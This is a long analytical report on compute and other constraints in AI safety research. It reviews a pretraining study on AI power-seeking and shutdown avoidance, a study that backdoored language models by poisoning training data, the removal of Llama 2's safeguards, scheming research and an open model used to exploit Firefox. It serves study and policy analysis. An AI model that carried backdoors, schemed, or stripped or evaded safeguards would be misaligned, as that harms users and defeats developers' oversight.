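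The team used other language models to write almost 15 million of these documents, about 11 billion tokens, in the style of news articles, research papers, textbooks and fiction. Generating them at $10 per million tokens would have cost $110,000, but the team mostly used small or open-weight models, which are much cheaper.

To measure behaviour, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on books, articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid being shut down. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to check whether any effect spread to new situations.

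The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The last column gives the results after further training, when the researchers also told the model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Training text | Situations in the documents | New situations | Situations in the documents, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
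| Extra documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new situations. The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker. With two options, a model that guesses gets 50%, so the 51% could reflect guessing rather than a tendency to choose the harmful action. A model that always picks the first option also gets 50%, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position, which would have pulled its score towards 50% and could explain part of the difference between its 45% and the filtered model's 31%.

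A later experiment gives better evidence that text about AI can make a model behave worse. The team trained the ordinary model on another 1 billion tokens, half of them from the artificial documents. The model then chose the harmful action 74% of the time, well above chance, when those documents described harmful AI, and only 1% of the time when they described well-behaved AI.

### How much survived later training?

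The fine-tuning that companies do before release could erase what a model learned in pre-training, so Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models in the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The difference between the ordinary model and the one pre-trained on text about well-behaved AI shrank from 36 to 25 percentage points. Training on another 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions barely changed the results.

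The model trained on documents about harmful AI throughout pre-training ended up better than the ordinary one, at 21% against 34%. But models trained on the same kind of documents only near the end of pre-training stayed worse, at about 42%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was exposed to it early, but they don't have a clear explanation.

The extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. On one reasoning test, the score fell from 66% to 55%. The team lacked the resources to train each version with several random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

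Even the large fall in harmful choices is limited evidence, because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well as an agent, and the models were too weak to test as agents. The artificial documents also resembled the test questions. When the team used stories with kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse. Training on the better documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

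OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model of about the same size, chose the harmful action 8% of the time when the researchers told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, slightly less than the 9% for Geodesic's best model in the table. Developers can evidently get a low score on this test without the documents. This doesn't show that the documents are useless, because OLMo 2 is more capable and had different training.

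None of the further training included reinforcement learning on long tasks, which frontier labs now use heavily. In a post about its plans, Geodesic Research says this stage may be the most important source of misalignment and that alignment has already worsened in replications of its work. It is now testing whether better training beforehand can prevent this.

### How many documents does it take to poison a model?

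Anyone who publishes text online can try to influence models trained on it. In a data-poisoning attack, an attacker plants documents to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an unrealistic amount of text to plant, so larger models seemed harder to attack.

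Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption in a joint study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of a larger model from that of more text. This gave eight combinations of model size and training data. For each, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds, so they trained

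8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey dangerous requests would be visible only after the model had been trained to refuse them.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the same 250 documents affected them about as strongly. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. So an attacker doesn't need to plant more text as models grow, at least within this range of sizes.

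Smaller experiments gave the same result. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on poisoned examples. In each case, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a commercial model dangerous. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, acting as an agent that steals data in certain situations. Souly and colleagues didn't try to get documents into a real company's training data, where filters might have removed them. They also didn't show that a backdoor from pre-training survives companies' safety training. In their smaller tests, further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and brief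 fine-tuning against the unwanted behaviour almost eliminated the one in Pythia. Earlier research on larger models found that some backdoors do survive safety training, so it's still unclear whether these would.

### Where did the 72 models train?

By the standard formula, training one of the largest models takes

6 × 13 × 10^9 × 260 × 10^9 = 2.03 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about 14,100 GPU-hours. All 72 take about 175,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $525,000 at $3 each. The nine largest models account for nearly three-quarters of this.

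The University of Bristol presents the study as one of Isambard-AI's successes, and Souly and colleagues thank the machine's staff. But they don't name the hardware they used for the 72 models. Their list of contributions credits those experiments to Javier Rando, who was affiliated with Anthropic and ETH Zurich, with advice from two other Anthropic researchers. Anthropic therefore supplied staff for the most compute-intensive part of the study, and may have supplied the GPUs too.

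These models could have trained on Isambard-AI only during a short period. In 2025, when the University of Bristol published *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*, almost 60 projects had used a total of about 100,000 GPU-hours on the machine's small first phase, fewer than were needed to train the 72 models. The full machine opened in August, two months before the paper appeared. It could have trained all 72 models in 32 hours if nobody else had been using it, so they may have trained there in August or September.

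Souly and colleagues ran the Pythia experiments on Baskerville, a smaller public supercomputer at the University of Birmingham. The poisoning study is therefore good evidence that public machines contribute to this kind of work, but not that they can replace a company's machines.

### What have other shared clusters supported?

The papers that the Center for AI Safety highlights from its cluster are mostly about models that others had trained. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, for example, built a lie detector for language models. It works by putting a fixed set of unrelated questions to the model after a suspected lie and using the answers to predict whether the model was lying. Pan, Chan and colleagues built a benchmark that measures whether AI agents deceive others, seek power and follow ethical rules.

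Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 on a budget of a few hundred dollars, reducing its refusal rate for harmful instructions to below 1%. This mattered for policy because a company that releases a model's weights can't rely on the model to keep refusing such instructions. The finding came up in the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings between senators and AI experts.

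A few hundred dollars buys roughly 100 H100-hours, or half a day on an eight-GPU node. A well-equipped university group could have done this project without CAIS. But at 16-bit precision, the largest Llama 2 model doesn't fit on a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. Access to even one node of a shared cluster could make the project possible for an academic with that computer.

NAIRR's contribution is harder to judge. The Department of Energy's summary of the first 35 projects doesn't name a safety study or a result. The University of Utah's work on compressed models, which used DeltaAI, is a clearer example, though it didn't involve pre-training.

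### Could one university node have done the same work?

The table estimates how long each experiment would take on a node of eight H100s. For the full runs in the Geodesic study, it uses the team's own figure of 20,000 GPU-hours, which includes further training. The formula gives 15,800 GPU-hours for pre-training and mid-training, so it is somewhat low here, even though the team's GPUs ran slightly faster than the 40% of peak assumed throughout.

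| Experiment | GPU-hours | Price | Time on one node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic: one full run | 20,000 | $60,000 | 104 days |
| Geodesic: four full runs | 80,000 | $240,000 | 14 months |
| Geodesic: mid-training only | 1,400 | $4,300 | 7 days |
| Geodesic: final 1 billion tokens only | 29 | $90 | 4 hours |
| Poisoning: one model with 13 billion parameters | 14,100 | $42,000 | 73 days |
| Poisoning: all 72 models | 175,000 | $525,000 | 2.5 years |
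| Poisoning: one short Pythia run | 18 | $54 | 2 hours |
| Removing Llama 2's safeguards | about 100 | about $300 | half a day |

Geodesic's four full runs produced the three new models in the main comparison and a fourth that combined filtering with documents about well-behaved AI. Each run took a little over three days on 256 GH200s. The team would have needed more than a year with a single node.

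Renting the GPUs would have been difficult too. Geodesic Research's funding application lists two earlier grants totalling about $335,000. The four runs would have used 42% of that at the $1.75 per GPU-hour that Tice and colleagues assume, or 72% at $3, leaving much less for salaries. None of the paper's authors lists a company as an employer, so the paper is better evidence than the poisoning study of what outsiders can do with a public machine. But the acknowledgements thank Cambridge Inference as well as Isambard-AI's operators for making the work possible, so the public machine may not have supplied all the compute.

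The team avoided a fifth full run by reusing a checkpoint from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered technical subjects out of pre-training data to build safeguards that are hard to remove. The checkpoint came from a model trained on ordinary text, which would have taken about 14,400 GPU-hours to pre-train again. A group that shares such a model can spare later groups from training their own baselines.

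Geodesic's most practical finding needed very little compute. After further training, and without any instruction about how to behave, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pre-training chose the harmful action 13% of the time, compared with 15% for the model that got such documents only in the final 1 billion tokens. The difference is small, although the full run took hundreds of times as much compute and used ten times as many artificial tokens. Once it had the documents, a university group could have run the shorter version on a downloaded model in an afternoon.

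But Tice and colleagues could tell that the low-compute version was nearly as good only because they had also trained the high-compute one. Some of their questions also required training from scratch. Nobody can remove text about AI from a model already trained on it, so measuring the effect of filtering requires a model trained without that text. The surprising finding that early exposure to bad behaviour may help also depended on training from scratch.

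The poisoning study also had a version that used much less compute. A Pythia run of 300 steps takes about 18 GPU-hours, and these runs led to the same conclusion as the 72 models. But poisoned examples made up 0.1% to 5% of the data in these runs, hundreds of times the share in the largest models. The short runs alone would have left good reason to doubt that 250 documents could matter among 260 billion tokens.

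A university could have run a smaller version of the experiment. Without the 13-billion-parameter models, and with one random seed instead of three, it would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, or 84 days on one node. It would still compare models from 600 million to 7 billion parameters. The full study covers a wider range of sizes and includes enough repetition to rule out a lucky result.

National supercomputers are therefore most useful when researchers need several models of about 1 to 15 billion parameters that differ only in their training data. One node is often enough for smaller models, and even the largest public awards cover few runs of much larger ones. Only two studies support this pattern, and AISI took part in both. Groups without such a partner may get far less compute. One full Geodesic run would use most of an average NAIRR allocation.

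Geodesic is now moving away from full pre-training. It found that mid-training is sufficient, which lets it work with much larger open-weight models than it could train itself. It mostly uses Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion process each token. Mid-training this model on 50 billion tokens would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, an eighth of what one of the earlier full runs took. But updating all its weights would require 1.9 TB of memory, or at least three nodes of eight H100s. A shared machine is still useful for this work, mainly because it can join several nodes together.

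### Have frontier labs used the results?

Geodesic Research claims that frontier labs now use its techniques in production and cites recent work by Anthropic as an example. The University of Bristol adds that OpenAI has used Geodesic's artificial documents in experiments. Both have an interest in showing the work was influential, and neither claim comes from the labs. Using the documents in experiments doesn't mean that OpenAI trained a released model on them.

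The claims are plausible, though. Geodesic's advisers include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the method only requires a developer to add documents to its training data. Labs also told Geodesic that they could adopt changes to mid-training more easily than changes to pre-training. If so, the mid-training version, which took the least compute, is the most useful to them.

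Anthropic helped run the poisoning study, so it knew the result before it was published. The AI Security Institute's announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, says the partners published the study to encourage other developers to protect their models. Neither the announcement nor the paper reports that Anthropic or any other lab has changed how it screens training data.

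## Would more compute remove the main constraint?

More compute would help most safety researchers but probably wouldn't remove their main constraint, which seems to be a shortage of experienced people. Extra compute would make a bigger difference to groups that train large models, such as Geodesic Research. Researchers who want to study a closed model's internals need its developer's permission, however many GPUs they have. The evidence is weak, because the best survey comparing compute with other needs dates from 2022 and covers AI research in general.

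### What the Georgetown survey found

Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States between late spring and July 2022. They drew up a list of about 31,000 people who had published at leading AI venues or worked in technical AI jobs, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry.

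Asked what they would spend money on first if their project's budget doubled, about 52% of respondents chose hiring researchers, programmers or engineers. Around a fifth chose more or better compute, and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute.

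Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years. One respondent wanted more compute but deliberately chose projects that didn't need it, and thought there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* similarly points out that academics have often responded to limited resources by developing ideas that others later scaled up.

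Academics had spent significantly less than industry researchers on compute for their most demanding project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. It helps explain the difference that 82% of the academics used machines on their own premises, which someone had already paid for. According to CSET, most academics also didn't see compute as a major reason to leave for industry.

Gelles and colleagues concluded that subsidised compute could even widen existing inequalities, because the researchers most likely to take it up already use a lot of it. Still, when asked what the government could usefully provide, 268 respondents chose compute, making it the second most popular choice after grants, which 325 chose.

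### Why the survey may be out of date

The survey closed about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many respondents worked on computer vision, robotics or other subjects where a few GPUs were often enough. Musser (2023), who co-wrote the survey, argued in an opinion piece that policy should suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models", but such models are now the main subject of AI safety research.

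Answers from respondents who worked on large language models would help here, but CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* had too few of them to support firm conclusions. Outside researchers can't look for patterns themselves because ethics rules prevent the survey team from releasing the responses, though the questionnaire and analysis code are public.

The similar GPU-hours are weak evidence that academics and industry had similar compute. GPU-hours don't account for chip speed, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used slower GPUs. The survey also had few respondents at the top of the range, so the team put everyone above 50,000 GPU-hours in one group. Meta used about 600 times that amount to train its largest Llama 3 model. The survey therefore can't show much about the scale at which labs and universities differ most.

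Some of the survey's results also suggest that compute was already a serious problem for a minority. The more compute respondents used, the more they worried about having enough in future, and academics who used the most were the most worried. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to report that their needs had grown faster than their access. Of all respondents, 76% had at least "sometimes" revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked compute, and a revised project may answer a smaller question than the original.

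The budget question also favours hiring. Doubling a typical academic project's budget might pay for another researcher but wouldn't pay for a cluster, so hiring could be the sensible choice even for a group that badly needs more GPUs. The new researcher would then have to share the group's existing GPUs.

The surveys by Lee and colleagues and by Khandelwal and colleagues found more frustration, but they focused on compute and didn't ask respondents to weigh it against staff or data. Hao and colleagues found that papers that used more compute tended to receive more citations. This doesn't show that the compute caused the citations, because well-funded groups can afford both more GPUs and more experienced staff.

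### What do safety researchers lack?

There is little evidence on safety researchers in particular. No one appears to have surveyed a large sample of them on how compute compares with staff, data and access to models as a constraint on their work.

The closest available evidence comes from 23 interviews that MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main shortage was senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffers, so even organisations with money often can't grow. These organisations look for people who can choose their own projects and work with little supervision.

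There is no similar shortage of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from safety fellowships in 2026, and reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Extra GPUs would let some of these people run experiments on their own, but they would still have no one to tell them which experiments were worth running.

The interviews are better evidence of a talent shortage than of a compute surplus. MATS Research asked about hiring and skills, so its interviewees had little reason to bring up GPUs. It also trains researchers, which gives it an interest in showing that the field needs them. One of the recommendations suggests that the shortages of talent and compute are connected. Interviewees wanted trainees to practise on shared clusters and large codebases, because safety organisations need people who can work on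 big engineering projects. Skills such as running a job on 30 nodes are hard to learn without access to a cluster of that size.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a 2026 forum post, compares how much compute limits different kinds of AI research. It rates ten areas from 1 to 10, where a high score means extra labour would help a lot and compute is less of a limit. The five safety areas average 8.1 and the five capability areas 4.5. Among the safety areas, theory scores 10, interpretability 7.9, and scalable oversight, which develops ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, 6.8. The scores combine one person's judgement, after about a week of thinking, with ratings from three chatbots. Even if the scores are right, safety researchers could need less compute than capability researchers and still not have enough.

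Researchers' reasons for choosing labs over universities could also indicate how much compute matters. In *Career update*, Carlini explains why he joined Anthropic instead of going into academia or starting a nonprofit. He wanted to influence the design of frontier models before companies deployed them, thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and could easily leave if the job went badly. None of these reasons is about compute, but he was already at a frontier lab and may have taken a large supply for granted.

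Researchers who train large models report running out of compute. One of Fortune's sources said a shortage had stopped the Superalignment team's more ambitious projects, and Tice and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train each of their models with several random seeds. A shortage of supervisors probably affects more safety groups, but compute may well be the bigger problem for those that train large models.

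### What GPUs can't buy

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides what outside evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time. For a closed model, evaluators have to get all three from the developer. The paper proposes levels of access that match what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

Outsiders also can't easily buy frontier labs' reinforcement-learning set-ups. An average NAIRR allocation would roughly cover one long-task run on a 70-billion-parameter model, but a team also needs thousands of realistic tasks, a reliable way to score each attempt, and software that runs many attempts at once. Labs develop much of this privately and use it on models they haven't released. An outside team could build its own version, but would not know whether a problem it found also occurs in a lab's version.

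Researchers outside the labs also can't study how safety methods are put into products. MATS Research says a lab's engineers have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. It concludes that this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". An academic may show that a method works on an open-weight model and never find out why no company adopted it.

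Engineers are easier to obtain than a closed model's weights because they can be hired, but an allocation of GPU-hours usually comes without the money to hire them. Teams without specialist engineers may get only half as much out of each GPU. One respondent in Gelles and colleagues' study warned that moving to a government machine would require technical staff to manage the change. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether researchers at poorer institutions will know how to use national machines at all.

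Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, got access to a closed model without owning the compute behind it. In 2024, he was studying scheming in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. A model schemes when it pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developers. After he had done almost all of the project at Redwood, Anthropic took him on as a contractor and gave him the same access to its models as an employee. This let him redo some experiments in simpler and better ways and add new ones. He also worked with members of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team.

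Greenblatt recommended that other labs try this. He argued that a researcher who stays outside the company has fewer conflicts of interest, and that the company has less control over how the public hears about the research. He also thought outside researchers could help labs avoid duplicating one another's work. He asked Anthropic to pay him as little as possible, and as a contractor he received no shares.

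The arrangement still gave Anthropic some influence. Greenblatt signed a confidentiality agreement and checked his public description of it with the company's communications team. A critic replied that Greenblatt would now have more to lose by criticising Anthropic. Greenblatt agreed that this was a concern for any researcher who might want something from a lab, but attributed it to depending on access in general rather than to being a contractor.

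Few researchers can get access this way, because the lab chooses whom to trust and its staff have to spend time on each person. In 2023, OpenAI similarly let only a few academics, including Jacob Steinhardt, fine-tune GPT-4. A public allocation at least has published criteria, and the company under study doesn't decide who gets it.

### Can open-weight models replace closed ones?

Many researchers can avoid the problem of access by studying open-weight models, which are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158).

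An open-weight model is also a large gift of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. At the conversion used throughout, that is

5.8 × 10^24 ÷ 1.44 × 10^18 = 4.0 million GPU-hours,

which would cost about $12 million to rent. Anyone who downloads the model gets the result of nearly three times the largest award in Britain's open call.

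A lag of four months hardly matters for many safety questions. Researchers can learn a lot from a model that is slightly behind about how models represent deception, whether a lie detector works, or how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research among the benefits of open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that outsiders can check whether an open model behaves as its developer claims.

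Open models are especially useful for studying what an attacker could do with a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

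Research on other models doesn't settle questions about a particular closed model. If researchers found that GLM-5.3 deceives its users, they still wouldn't know whether Claude does, because the two companies trained their models differently. For instance, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' document about introspection helped a Qwen model but confused a Llama one.

Four months is also long compared with the time between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later. By the time an open model matches a closed one, the company may have replaced the closed one, and any harm from its faults will already have happened.

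### How long is the lag?

The four-month figure is one of the lower estimates. The other estimates in the table are for the best open-weight models, except the last, which is for models small enough to run on a consumer GPU.

| What is compared | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
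| Visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |
| Models that fit on a consumer GPU, August 2025 | Epoch AI | up to a year |

*How far behind are open models* uses about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later.

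The lag on private benchmarks was nearly twice as long, perhaps because developers of open models had trained on some of the public questions. But the private figure could be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through third-party providers, which can introduce faults that lower the scores. Some closed-model developers may also have had an advantage on supposedly private tests.

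Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, puts the lag on Epoch's index at three to seven months since R1. It describes such comparisons as incomplete because they test models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools developers train them with. The true lag could therefore be longer or shorter.

A researcher's own lag depends on their GPUs, because the best open-weight models can be enormous. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI. At 16-bit precision, its weights take

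2.8 × 10^12 × 2 bytes = 5.6 TB,

which fills 70 H100s. Renting the nine nodes needed to run it would cost $216 an hour. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would bring this down to three nodes, but ordinary fine-tuning would take 560 GPUs, more than nine-tenths of NAIRR's Vista. These are nearly three times the requirements for the trillion-parameter models discussed earlier.

A researcher with one desktop GPU may be working up to a year behind the frontier, while one with several connected nodes may be only four to ten months behind. The estimate for consumer GPUs is from 2025 and may be out of date. Still, it shows that open weights only partly make up for a lack of compute, because the models are free but only well-equipped groups can use the best ones.

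The supply of open models also depends on companies that could stop providing them. Alibaba has released many Qwen models openly, but offers the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max only as a paid service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models could enable serious misuse if developers released the weights, even with safeguards. This risk gives developers more reason to withhold weights as open models become more capable.

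### Would AI research agents widen the gap?

AI agents that do research could make compute matter more than it did in 2022. A lab with enough compute can start a hundred agents in an afternoon, much faster than it could hire and train a hundred good researchers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicts that research results will depend increasingly on how much computation a researcher can pay for. It warns that universities could then end up hiring and promoting the people with the biggest budgets without having decided to.

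Automated safety researchers could shift costs toward compute. In Anthropic's larger runs, each agent used eight H100s, which would cost $24 an hour to rent, about six times what the agent itself cost in the main experiment. An academic with four H100s would have only half the GPUs that one such agent used.

Giving everyone the same agents wouldn't close the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes this point about competition between companies: if both sides benefit equally from a new technique, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. The gap in results could even grow. As an illustration, suppose that a group's output is proportional to its compute raised to the power *a*. A lab with ten times the compute then produces

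10^0.3 = 2 times as much if *a* is 0.3, and 10^0.7 = 5 times as much if *a* is 0.7.

If agents raise *a* by doing work that used to need people, the lab's lead grows even though the compute ratio stays the same. Nobody appears to have measured *a* for safety research, either before or after agents came into use.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the related question of whether AI that improves its own software could make very fast progress without more chips. The best objection, according to the paper, is that the research would run short of compute for experiments. If so, cheap agents would be worth most to those with GPUs for them to use.

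There is some evidence that more compute would not remove the main constraint. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent eight research tasks on A6000 workstation GPUs, then repeated them on eight H100s. The average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concluded that the agent was limited by poor experimental design rather than compute. But the test was small, with one agent and three trials per task, and the study found that its automated reviewers gave agents' papers too much credit. A better agent might also make better use of the H100s.

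Safety research may benefit less than capability research from large numbers of agents, because it is often hard to tell whether a safety experiment has succeeded. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates the quality of feedback at 3.4 out of 10 on average for the five safety areas, compared with 7.5 for capabilities. An agent can check whether it has made training more efficient by measuring the running costs, but it can't check a theory of deception so easily, so people would have to read the theories that thousands of agents produced. Senior researchers' time would remain the limit, except on problems that already have benchmarks, like those Anthropic's agents worked on.

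Some apparent successes may also come from using more compute rather than a better method. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes tests in which web agents with added skill and memory modules rarely outperformed a plain agent given the same number of tokens. The survey therefore recommends that researchers report how much compute their agents used and compare methods at equal compute. Without this information, an outside group could copy a lab's compute-intensive method when a simpler one would have worked as well with the same compute.

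Agents could help outsiders catch up in some areas, since a well-equipped university group could afford to repeat Anthropic's main experiment. Agents that can write and debug code for many GPUs would also supply some of the engineering help that labs already have and universities lack. But someone still has to notice bad code, and MATS Research reports that senior engineers use AI tools much more effectively than juniors, who often accept poor code without question. Agents could therefore help a group with one experienced engineer a great deal, while unsupervised students might just make mistakes faster.
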